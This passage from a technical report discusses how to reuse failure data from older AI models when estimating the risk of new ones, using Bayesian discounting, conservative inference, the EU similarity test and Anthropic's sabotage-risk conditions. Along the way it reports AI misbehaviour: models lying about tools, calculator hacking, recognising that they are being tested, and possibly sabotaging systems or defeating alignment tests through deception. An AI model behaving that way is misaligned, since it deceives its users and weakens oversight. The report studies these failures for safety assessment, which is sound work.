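The same method helps in the 50-failure example. Here the vague part is Gamma(0.5, 10,000), which has the same mean as the old record but counts as only half a failure. The table shows how the estimate depends on the starting weight when the new model fails at its true rate of 20 per 100,000.

| Starting weight of old record | Weight after 4 failures in 20,000 | Estimate per 100,000 | Weight after 20 failures in 100,000 | Estimate per 100,000 |
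|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.3 | 100% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 82% | 7.0 | 0.2% | 19 |
| 50% | 34% | 12 | below 0.1% | 19 |

After 20 failures, the mixture gives the old record almost no weight, while the ordinary prior still produces an estimate that is a third of the true rate. After only four failures, however, the mixture's estimate depends heavily on the starting weight.

The vague part also needs care, because making it too vague defeats its purpose. Suppose the analyst considers every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent of conversations equally likely. This spreads the probability so thinly that four failures in 20,000 conversations have a probability of only 1 in 20,001. Under the old record, that result has a probability of about 1.6 per cent, which is low but still far higher. The old record's weight would therefore rise from 50 to 99.7 per cent, when it should fall because the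 record predicted the result badly.

### What drug regulators ask for

*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, draft guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2026, distinguishes static from dynamic discounting. Static discounting gives the old data a fixed weight, for example through a power prior. In dynamic discounting, such as a mixture prior, the weight depends on how well the old and new data agree. According to the guidance, dynamic methods protect better when the old and new data conflict, but require the analyst to make more choices.

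The FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends that companies justify how much weight they give old data, but it doesn't set a standard weight. The factors it lists include how recent the data are and whether medical care has changed since. It also recommends that companies choose the prior in advance, simulate what would happen if it were wrong, and report its effective sample size, meaning how many patients in the new trial would provide as much information as the prior does. In one of the FDA's examples, a trial in children borrows from trials in adults. At full weight, the adult results alone could be enough to declare the drug effective, regardless of the results in children.

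European guidance is at an earlier stage. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists the weight of prior information among the questions the agency still has to address. The agency plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and a final version in June 2028.

An AI developer could adopt most of the FDA's recommendations unchanged. Choosing the weight in advance is especially important, because a developer that had already seen the new model's first failures could pick whichever weight made the model look safest.

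### Weights from measured change

Actuaries can derive the weights from data. Insurers often base a customer's premium partly on that customer's own past claims and partly on the average for similar customers. They give the customer's own claims more weight when they have more claims history, just as exposure determined the weights in the first section. Weighting by the amount of history works less well if the customer's risk is changing.

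Mahler (1990), in *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters*, illustrates the problem with the win-loss records of baseball teams, whose strength changes over the years. Past seasons help to predict the next one, but old seasons help less than recent ones. Mahler shows that the weights with the smallest average squared error are the solution of a set of linear equations. With one equation for each past year i, they are

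Σ z_j · Cov(X_i, X_j) = Cov(X_i, X_next)

summed over all past years j. Here X is a year's result, z is the weight it receives, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how closely two years' results move together. Whatever weight is left over goes to the group average.

In an invented example with two past years of results, half the variance comes from real differences between teams and half from luck. If the teams never changed, each year would get a weight of one third. If the correlation in a team's true strength is 0.7 between successive years and 0.49 between years two apart, the latest year gets a weight of 0.30 and the one before it 0.14. *Credibility With Shifting Risk Parameters, Risk Heterogeneity, and Parameter Uncertainty* (Mahler, 1998) extends the method to several kinds of insurance pricing.

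The insurer measures how much risks have changed and calculates the weights from that. An AI analyst could do the same with model generations.

### How much an old record is worth

When data arrive in a series, the simplest approach is a forgetting factor, which forecasters and control engineers use to track quantities that drift. At each change of model, the analyst multiplies the accumulated failures and exposure by a number φ below one, so a record k generations old has a weight of φ^k. Even if φ is one half, when every model produces 50 failures, the prior for each new model eventually approaches the weight of 50 failures (25 + 12.5 + 6.25 and so on). Whether that is too much weight depends on how much failure rates change between generations.

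A random walk makes this explicit. Suppose that at each new generation the logarithm of the failure rate moves up or down by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The derivation and figures that follow are original calculations based on standard results:

1. An estimate of the log rate from n failures has a variance of about 1/n.
2. Each generation since then adds a variance of σ², so k generations add kσ².
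3. As an estimate of the current log rate, the old record therefore has a variance of 1/n + kσ².
4. If m failures on the current system would give the same variance, then 1/m = 1/n + kσ².

The effective number of events, meaning the number of failures on the current system that would be as informative as the old record, is therefore

m = 1 / (1/n + kσ²)

However large n is, m can't exceed 1/(kσ²). The table uses σ = ln 2 (about 0.69), which means that about two thirds of changes are smaller than a factor of two in either direction, and about one in twenty is larger than a factor of four.

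| Failures in the old record | Worth after 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Fifty failures on the previous model are worth two on the current one, and a thousand are hardly worth more. Once the analyst knows the old rate fairly well, almost all the remaining uncertainty is about how much the rate has changed, and more old data can't reduce it. (The formula is rough for very small counts, and it doesn't work for a record without any failures.)

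This also explains why the weight in a power prior is so hard to choose. The right weight is m/n, or 1/(1 + nkσ²), which depends on the size of the record. For 50 failures one generation old it is 0.04, but for 1,000 it is about 0.002. An analyst who applied 0.04 to the larger record would count it as 40 failures, nearly twenty times the right number. Forgetting factors are hard to choose for the same reason.

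The shelf life of a record is how long it keeps a stated share s of its information. Setting m/n equal to s gives

k = (1/s − 1) / (nσ²)

With σ = ln 2, a record of 50 failures would lose half its information in 0.04 generations, long before the first replacement, while a record of two failures would take about one generation. Larger records have a shorter shelf life because they start with more precision, but they are never worth less than smaller ones.

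Adding the records of still older models hardly helps. If every earlier generation also had 50 failures, combining them all would raise the prior's worth from 1.998 to 2.001 failures. The older records add a little more when failures are rare. With two failures per generation, they raise the prior's worth from about 1.0 to 1.3 failures.

### The 50-failure example again

If the 50 failures come from the previous generation, they count as two, so the prior becomes Gamma(2, 40,000). Its mean is still 5 per 100,000. After 4 failures in 20,000 conversations, the posterior is Gamma(6, 60,000), with a mean of 10 per 100,000. This is closer to the true rate of 20 per 100,000 than the undiscounted estimate of 5.3.

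The estimate is still only half the true rate, but it will improve much faster. It reaches 15 per 100,000 after 80,000 conversations and 16 failures, compared with 2,000,000 conversations and about 400 failures without discounting. The 95 per cent interval now runs from about 3.7 to 19 per 100,000, just missing the true rate.

It misses partly because a gamma distribution is a poor match for a random walk. Gamma(2, 40,000) gives a probability of only 0.3 per cent that the new rate is above 20 per 100,000, while the random walk gives 2.5 per cent. An analyst worried about large increases would do better to use the log-normal distribution that the random walk implies. Updating it requires a computer, but the estimate after four failures rises from 10 to about 12 per 100,000.

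### Real values of σ

The failure rates that Williams and colleagues published for successive ChatGPT models give an estimate of σ. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the typical change in the log rate (the root mean square over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour) was 0.76. Some of this is chance, because a few of the counts were small. Subtracting the variance expected from chance leaves a σ of about 0.71, almost exactly a factor of two, so the invented value of ln 2 was realistic. With a σ of 0.71, the 50 failures count as 1.9, and the estimate after the first four new failures is again about 10 per 100,000.

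Some kinds of failure change faster than others. For the 11 kinds of harmful content, σ was about 0.59, so a record from the previous model counts as at most 2.9 failures. For the other nine kinds, which are mostly forms of dishonesty, σ was about 0.84, so the maximum is 1.4.

Nuclear failure data stay useful far longer than AI failure data. If a nuclear failure rate typically changes by 3 per cent a year in either direction (σ = 0.03 per year), a record of 50 failures is worth 48 after one year and 30 after 15 years, and loses half its information in 22 years. If an AI developer releases a new generation every seven weeks and the failure rate typically doubles or halves each time (σ = ln 2 per generation), a record of any size is worth at most 0.3 failures after a year.

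Even that may be too generous, because failure rates also vary from week to week while a model is in use, and a developer may change how it measures them.

### A test on GPT-5.4

One way to test the method is to set aside GPT-5.4's results and estimate σ from the two earlier changes of model. Leaving out extremism, which had almost no cases in GPT-5, the other eight kinds of harmful content with rates for all four models give a σ of about 0.54.

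The 95 per cent intervals centred on GPT-5.2's 20 failure rates, allowing for both σ and sampling error, contain 17 of GPT-5.4's actual rates, when ideally they would contain 19. This is far better than using the old rates undiscounted, since about 12 of the 20 changed by more than sampling error would normally allow.

The three misses were lying about tools, calculator hacking, and the model reasoning that it is being tested, all of which are outside harmful content. The intervals worked for harmful content, which σ was estimated from, and did less well for other kinds of failure. This is a small test on one company's models, but it suggests that analysts should estimate σ separately for each kind of failure.

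The same eight kinds of harmful content show how unstable σ is.

| Change of model | σ | Most that the older record can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 2.1 failures |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 10 failures |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 9 failures |

An analyst who had seen only the second change would have valued old data about five times as highly as an analyst who had seen only the first. Tracking more kinds of failure doesn't solve this, because one change in training can shift many of them together. The analyst needs data from more generations of models, but by the time those exist, the developer may be training its models quite differently.

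For a single kind of failure, σ is very uncertain. If three changes of model give an estimate of 0.7, the 95 per cent interval for the true value runs from about 0.4 to 2.6. A large record from the previous model would then be worth between 0.15 and 6 failures.

The method also assumes that the next change will be like earlier ones. This seems reasonable for routine releases, but it would be hard to defend for a model trained by a new method or given much more freedom to act.

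### Drift and jumps

A steady trend moves a failure rate further over time than a random walk with steps of the same size. In a random walk, increases and decreases partly cancel, so the typical distance from the starting point grows only with the square root of time. A failure rate that falls by 3 per cent every year will be about 37 per cent lower after 15 years, whereas a random walk with yearly steps of that size would typically move it by about 12 per cent. Under the trend, fifty failures from 15 years ago would count as only about 4.4 failures when estimating the current rate, compared with 30 under the random walk.

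The remedy is to add a trend term, which shifts the old rate by the expected change before discounting it. This helps only if the analyst knows the trend well. A slope estimated from 465 events over 15 years has a standard error of about 1 percentage point a year, and correcting for that trend would raise the worth of those 50 failures to about 22. A slope estimated from 20 events has a standard error of about 5 points, and the corrected record would be worth less than two. For the ChatGPT models, whose rates reversed direction more than half the time, a trend term would probably make the estimate worse.

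The FDA's guidance suggests a similar correction for a known bias when there is reliable evidence of its size. In AI, that evidence could come from running the old and new models on the same tasks.

Another problem is that normally distributed steps make large jumps very rare. With σ = ln 2, a tenfold increase in one generation should happen only about once in 2,200 model changes. Few people would rely on that estimate when a developer is about to give its model access to other people's servers. Suppose instead that one change in ten is a jump, with a standard deviation of ln 10. The probability of a tenfold increase is then about 1 in 60, and the maximum worth of the previous model's record drops from 2.1 failures to about 1.0.

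A robust mixture suits this situation, with a random walk as the main part and a vague part to allow for jumps. The analyst still has to choose how likely a jump is, but can change that figure for each release. Developers usually know beforehand that they are adding tools, removing a filter or opening the model to new users, so they can lower the old record's weight in advance.

### What a weight can't fix

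A dynamic method can detect a conflict between old and new data only after the new model has failed more or less often than expected. In the 50-failure example, a mixture that began with 90 per cent confidence in the old record took 20 failures to abandon it. That delay may be acceptable when the failures are invented search results, but not when each one helps someone commit a violent crime. For the rarest failures, a successor might replace the model before the method had any useful data.

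A developer can get some of those failures without harming anyone by replaying old conversations through the new model. But simulated failures also need discounting, because the simulation has errors too, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of the discount. Judging by its errors for GPT-5.4, the simulation by Williams and colleagues was worth about 1.3 real failures per category, however many conversations they replayed. Excluding calculator hacking, where its error was very large, it was worth about 3.2. The old rates were worth 1.7 by the same measure, or 1.9 without calculator hacking. So the simulation was better evidence than the old rates in most categories, but a few real failures would outweigh it with or without calculator hacking.

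Discounting can't help with a kind of failure that the old system had no opportunity to commit, such as a break-in by a chatbot without access to servers, because there is no exposure to reweight. A mixture prior would then consist only of its vague part, so the estimate would depend entirely on how the analyst chose that part. If the failure was possible and never happened, the record contains evidence that the old rate was low, but the analyst has to show that the opportunities existed.

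## The claim that a new version is no worse than the old

In the last section's random walk, a failure rate is equally likely to rise or fall with each generation. Developers will usually object that they built the new model to be better. If that is true, the old model's record might be stronger evidence about the new one. Even a record without failures, which the discounting formula can't handle, might then support a claim about the new model.

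Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied this problem in detail. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines what an analyst can conclude about a new system from knowledge of the old one and a belief that the new one is no worse. It measures reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. A demand is an emergency for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and it could be a conversation for a chatbot.

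### The worst prior that fits

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior. An analyst who writes down Beta(1, 1,000) has assigned a probability to every possible range of failure probabilities, and probably has evidence for very few of them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which does not require a complete prior. The analyst states only the beliefs they can defend, such as being 80 per cent sure that the system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that leads to the worst conclusion given the test results, and the analyst reports that conclusion.

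Small doubts matter a great deal in such calculations. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagine an analyst who is 99 per cent sure that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and who thinks that otherwise it fails at most once in a thousand. The bound on the chance of failure at the next demand is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

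This is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. Proving an even lower failure probability for the case where the claim is right would hardly change the result.

### Putting numbers on the claim

Littlewood and colleagues write the no-worse claim as

P(new ≤ old) = c

where "new" and "old" are the two systems' unknown probabilities of failure on demand. Several industries use such claims informally, but the paper's authors knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on c.

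Suppose an analyst is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that the new system is no worse. Both beliefs are true together with a probability of at least 0.99 + 0.90 − 1, or 0.89. In that case the new system also fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The analyst has said nothing about the other 11 per cent, so in the worst case the new system then fails every time. The worst-case expected failure probability is

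0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.11

Tests quickly improve on this, because a system that always fails can't pass one. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst prior puts the 11 per cent of doubt at a failure probability of about 0.002. That is high enough to raise the average, yet a system that fails this often would still pass all the tests 13.5 per cent of the time. The worst-case expectation is now 0.00104. The table shows how it depends on the number of tests and on c.

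| Tests passed without a failure | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

The figure never falls below 0.001, because the analyst always considers it possible that the old system fails exactly once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is exactly as good. No finite number of successful tests of the new system can rule this out.

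The no-worse claim matters most when there are few tests. After 1,000 tests, raising c from 0.9 to 1 makes almost no difference. An analyst who knew nothing about the old system and started from a uniform prior would also get about 0.001 (1/1,002), although a uniform prior is less cautious than the worst-case method.

To get below the floor, the analyst has to specify more about the old system. If they can defend a full distribution for its failure probability, such as Beta(1, 1,000) (mean about 0.001), the floor becomes the value that this probability has a 1 − c chance of being below. That value is about 0.0001 for c = 0.9 and 0.00001 for c = 0.99. The floor disappears if the analyst can defend a large enough probability that the old system has no faults at all. That may be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system, but nobody could defend it for a chatbot.

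### Why the old system's distribution is not a cautious prior

Even if an analyst is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, using the old system's full distribution as the prior for the new one can understate the risk. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this distribution is the worst case before any tests, but becomes too optimistic once the new system starts passing them.

In their example, the old system's failure probability has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, and c = 1. An analyst who uses this distribution as the prior for the new system gets a mean failure probability of 0.9/(900.9 + n) after n successful tests. The table compares this mean with the worst case.

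| Tests passed without a failure | Old distribution as prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000999 | 0.000999 |
| 1,000 | 0.000473 | 0.000500 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.000138 |
| 100,000 | 0.000009 | 0.000026 |

The worst case is about 1.7 times the simple estimate after 10,000 tests and about 3 times the estimate after 100,000.

A simpler invented example shows why. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be good, failing once in 100,000 demands, or bad, failing once in 100. An analyst who gives the new system the same prior and sees it pass 1,000 tests can all but rule out that it is bad, because a bad system would pass all 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts. The new system's estimated failure rate drops to about 1 in 100,000 demands.

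Now suppose the developer has improved the system, but only where it was bad. If the old system was good, the new one is equally good. If the old one was bad, the new one fails once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 100, so the new system is at least as good in both cases. But a system with that lower failure rate still passes 1,000 tests 37 per cent of the time, so passing them no longer rules out the worse case. The correct estimate after the tests is about 28 in 100,000, or 27 times the simple estimate.

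The improvement has made the new system safer and the test results less informative. An analyst who reuses the old distribution counts the passed tests as evidence against very bad systems, but the improvement may already have turned those into mediocre ones, which are much harder to detect. In the Beta example with 10,000 tests, the worst prior is the old distribution with the 76 per cent of its probability above 0.000238 moved down to that value. A system with that failure probability passes all the tests about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about once in 22,000 attempts for a system at the old mean.

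Discounting doesn't remove the problem. In the 50-failure example, the discounted prior was Gamma(2, 40,000). If a new model had 200,000 conversations without a failure, the usual update would give a mean of 0.8 failures per 100,000 conversations. If the analyst were certain only that the new model was no worse than a system with that prior distribution, the mean could be as high as about 1.2.

### Treating successive systems as independent draws

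Nuclear analysts often use a two-stage model to combine records from several systems. It treats the systems' failure rates as draws from a common distribution, like the school averages in the first section, and adds a prior for the shape of that distribution.

Littlewood and colleagues object that the analyst must specify a prior for the shape of a distribution of failure rates, which is even harder to justify than a prior for a single rate. They add that the old systems must be relevant to the new one, which is difficult to show for software. Even similar control systems can differ in important ways between industries.

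The model also conflicts with the no-worse claim. If two systems are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the better one before there are any data, so c is one half. If the old system then has an excellent record, the new one is probably worse. An analyst who believes a developer has deliberately improved a particular system needs a model in which the new failure rate depends on the old one.

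### When good news about the old system hurts

Even with a high c, a better record for the old system doesn't always raise confidence in the new one. In another invented example, there is a 90 per cent probability that both systems fail once in 1,000 demands, and a 10 per cent probability that the old system never fails and the new one fails once in 100. The no-worse claim therefore holds with c = 0.9. The old system then handles 5,000 demands without a failure. This would be very unlikely if it failed once in 1,000 demands, so the second case becomes far more probable. Confidence that the new system is no worse falls from 90 to about 6 per cent.

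*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes the same effect in a worst-case calculation for self-driving cars. Confidence in the new version rises with the old version's failure-free record up to about 500 million demands, and then falls. The paper avoids this by using a stronger claim, "unconditional improvement", that the new system is no worse than the old with probability c, however good the old one turns out to be. An endless failure-free record for the old system then justifies a confidence of c that the new one meets its target, and any further confidence has to come from testing the new system itself.

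Whether an analyst can make the stronger claim depends on how the developer changed the system. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives an example of a change that supports the claim and one that doesn't. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, every failure of the new system should also have been a failure of the old one. The new system is then no worse, whatever the old failure rate was, unless the monitor itself causes failures. If engineers instead build a replacement from scratch with better methods, the evidence is only that systems built this way are usually better. This replacement could be unusually poor, or the old system unusually good. A newly trained AI model is much more like the replacement.

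The gain from old data can be modest even when the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. They set c at 0.9 because difficult situations make up 9 per cent of driving in summer and 14 per cent in winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They leave changes to the car's software for future work.

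### Confidence from a record without failures

A related method predicts how long a system will keep working without a failure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, start with a probability P that the system has no relevant faults and so will never fail. They assume nothing about how often it fails otherwise. After an amount of failure-free operation T, the worst-case probability of getting through a further kT without a failure is the lowest value, over all u between 0 and 1, of

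[P + (1 − P) · u^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P) · u]

where u is the probability that a faulty system would have survived the past operation. To be 95 per cent sure of as much failure-free operation again (k = 1), the analyst must have been 82 per cent sure at the start that the system had no faults. For five times as much, the figure is 92 per cent. For a hundred times as much it is 95 per cent, so the record adds practically nothing to what the analyst already believed.

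The method measures how much a model is used rather than how long, so growing use shortens the period it covers. Suppose a model has run for seven weeks without a serious failure, and the analyst can justify k = 1. If people then use it three times as much, the confidence lasts a little over two weeks. That confidence ends when the developer replaces the model, unless the analyst can defend a no-worse claim for the successor. Bishop and colleagues suggested combining the two methods but had not yet worked out how.

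Bishop and colleagues think their method suits a self-driving crane in a factory better than a consumer car with frequent updates, because both the system and its use have to stay the same. A single accident also destroys all the confidence built up so far, because it proves that the system had a fault. Developers would try to fix the fault, but Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate fluctuate instead of steadily falling.

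In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the worst-case calculation to records that contain failures. The analyst divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and states how likely each range is. Suppose the analyst wants to be about 99 per cent sure that a system will handle the next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the analyst states only three ranges, each with the same probability it has under the uniform prior, it takes 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within each range, which the analyst may have had no reason to believe.

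If one test fails, the total number of tests needed doubles to 9,229 with the uniform prior, and the worst-case total rises to 52,320. With fewer than three ranges, one failure would make the worst-case probability of future success zero, regardless of the number of successes.

### Which premises hold for a frontier model

Littlewood and colleagues had in mind a purpose-built system, such as reactor protection software, whose replacement does the same job in the same surroundings. They also assumed that the new system passes a series of independent tests that represent its real use.

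The claim that a new version is no worse than the old can be false when the two don't have the same function, and a new frontier model usually does more than the old one. For example, a chatbot without access to servers can't break into one, so a successor that works as an agent is no worse in this respect only if it never breaks into a server.

For failures that both models can commit, the record gives a rough idea of c. In the OpenAI data that Williams and colleagues published, GPT-5.4 failed less often than GPT-5.2 in only 7 of 20 categories, or 35 per cent. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the data don't support a c of 0.9 for a new model just because it is newer. In the earlier example, a c of 0.35 would raise the worst case before testing from 0.11 to 0.66. After 1,000 successful tests, the worst case would be only 0.00145, because by then it depends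 mostly on the test results. The data also show that an analyst should make the claim separately for each kind of failure, since a new model will almost certainly be worse at something.

A developer can get better evidence by running both models on the same tasks. OpenAI's deployment simulations got the direction of larger changes right in 84 per cent of cases, so if a simulation predicts an improvement, a c of around 0.8 may be defensible for ordinary chat failures. That level of confidence leaves a lot of doubt about rare and serious failures. Suppose a developer is 84 per cent sure that a new model causes a disaster at most once in 10 million conversations, and thinks that otherwise the rate could be once in 10,000. The bound is then about 1.6 in 100,000, or 160 times the claimed rate.

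The claim assumes that both versions operate in the same environment, because even an unchanged or improved system can fail in a new one. Littlewood and colleagues mention the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no harder on it. The first Ariane 5 was destroyed as a result. For chatbots, the environment stays roughly the same over short periods, as OpenAI's comparison of old and new conversations suggested. It changes when a developer gives a model new tools or when users give it longer and riskier work.

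Replaying past conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising a test. But people who try to misuse a model don't choose their requests at random, and they share the ones that work, so their attempts aren't independent. A sample of past conversations also can't include attacks that people invent later.

The tests may also not be independent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 prompts with 100 rewordings each, and the model reacts to every rewording of a prompt in the same way, they provide only as much evidence as 100 tests. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that when an analyst allows for possible dependence, a failure-free run can give less confidence than a run with a few failures. This is because scattered failures are evidence that results don't come in long streaks, while an unbroken run of successes could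 be one long streak.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposed conservative Bayesian inference for systems that contain neural networks, on the expectation that these systems would fail very rarely or never. Frontier models fail more often than that in many categories. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in 207 of 100,000 answers, and at that rate 10,000 answers in a row without such a lie would happen about once in a billion attempts. An analyst can estimate the rate of such common failures by counting them. Results that assume failure-free testing matter for rare failures, where the other premises are hardest to check.

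The record also has to distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a log which doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers can make a safety monitor look more reliable than it is, even if the analyst tries to use the log cautiously. The same could happen with a filter for harmful requests if its log counted blocking a recipe and letting through instructions for a weapon as the same kind of error.

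The numerical guarantees don't apply to a new model generation, because too many of their premises fail. But the warning against using the old distribution as a cautious prior still applies, since it holds even when an analyst is certain that the new system is no worse. An analyst who is less certain has even less reason to think the old distribution is cautious.

The method suits changes that leave the model itself unchanged. If a developer keeps the same weights and adds a filter that blocks some answers, the old system would also have given most of the new system's harmful answers, and the stronger no-worse claim is plausible. Anthropic's Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra classifiers, comes close to this case. But when a classifier triggers, an older model answers instead, and it can make mistakes that Mythos 5 would have avoided. So even here the analyst would have to limit the no-worse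 claim to misuse, and test separately whether the older model's answers cause other kinds of harm.

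## Rules and company practice for carrying evidence over to a new model

A developer that signs the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) can skip some checks on a new model if it is no more dangerous than an older one. The code sets out when a developer may claim this. The claim is like the no-worse claims in the last section, except that nobody has to quantify it.

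The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it appeared on 10 July 2025, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this rule.

### The European similarity test

The developer first needs an older model to compare with, which the code calls a "safe reference model". It must meet three conditions:

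1. The developer has put it through the code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. Models that were on the market before the code appeared don't need this.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs everything a full assessment would require, including the weights.
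3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

The exemption for older models means that GPT-4, for example, could serve as a reference without any assessment under the code, as long as OpenAI had no reason to think it too dangerous.

A new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
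2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that it could expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

The developer applies these tests to one risk at a time. Every signatory to the code must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A new model could therefore count as similarly safe for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. Assessing each risk separately is sensible because GPT-5.4 was better than its predecessor in some categories of misbehaviour and worse in others.

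A model that passes doesn't need independent outside evaluation for that risk, but the developer still has to evaluate it internally. If the reference model later loses its status, for instance because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the checks it skipped. That is long enough for a company that releases a model every seven weeks to release three more.

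A model that advances the frontier will normally fail the benchmark test, because developers release such models for their greater capabilities. Gemini 4 Argon's gain on Terminal-Bench 4, for example, was far more than minor.

An equally capable model could fail the test by chance. Suppose a developer runs five relevant benchmarks on two equally capable models, and chance alone determines which one scores higher on each. The new model will score higher on at least one benchmark 31 times out of 32. The negligible margin of error reduces this risk, but the code also calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" when measurements are uncertain, which makes the test harder to pass. The rule mainly suits smaller, cheaper models and light updates.

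The third test has a different weakness, which is that it covers only known differences, and a developer that looks less carefully will know of fewer. Small changes could also add up, because the code's appendix on similar models does not stop a developer from comparing each model with the one just before it, as long as that earlier model has itself qualified as a reference.

Other regulators make similar comparisons. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get it cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise new safety questions. French railways require a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. Unlike the EU code, this lets a lower risk from one hazard offset a higher risk from another.

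The similarity test doesn't include failure rates, so a developer could follow the similarity rule without learning how often either model fails. Under the code, developers are supposed to review incident databases and information about similar models, including near misses, when they work out what could go wrong. The code therefore uses past failures mainly to identify risks.

### When Anthropic's old evidence stops applying

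Anthropic has written conditions of its own. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It then listed 13 claims that this conclusion depended on, with examples of what would undermine each one for a later model. Five of them show how specific the list was:

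| The conclusion depends on | It would be in doubt if |
|---|---|
| Anthropic having tested the new model's alignment | Anthropic fine-tuned a model for broad use and didn't repeat at least some of the tests (tiny updates are exempt) |
| The tests being able to detect skill at deception | A new method cut the failure rate on a sabotage test to less than half of Opus 4's |
| No new abilities that could defeat the tests | Reasoning improved by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress |
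| People being able to see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff had any real view of its behaviour in a risky setting |
| Gradual progress | The new model had five times as much reinforcement learning, or equivalent gains from pretraining |

These conditions are looser than the EU's benchmark test, because a new model can be somewhat more capable and still be covered. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, and Anthropic found no major new concern when it repeated a lighter version of its tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models recognised more often that they were being tested, which the original argument didn't cover.

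The evidence on Opus 4 therefore covered only one of these three later models. Anthropic had already released all three when it finalised the report in October 2025, so it was not predicting how long the evidence would last. Anthropic also removed from the public version its estimate of how much more computing power Opus 4 had used than its predecessor. METR saw the full text when it reviewed the report, but other outsiders can't check a condition like the fivefold limit.

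In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) kept almost the same list for Claude Opus 4.6. It added a condition about the model's skill at harmful actions that are hard to notice, and removed one about rival AI developers using Claude at scale. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview dropped the list. It says only that Anthropic will probably redo the analysis for any new training run that could change the result.

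| Report | Main models | Risk from misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Low |

These ratings can't serve as a numerical prior. According to the pilot report, Anthropic's staff didn't understand the possible routes to disaster well enough to agree on a probability. A change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

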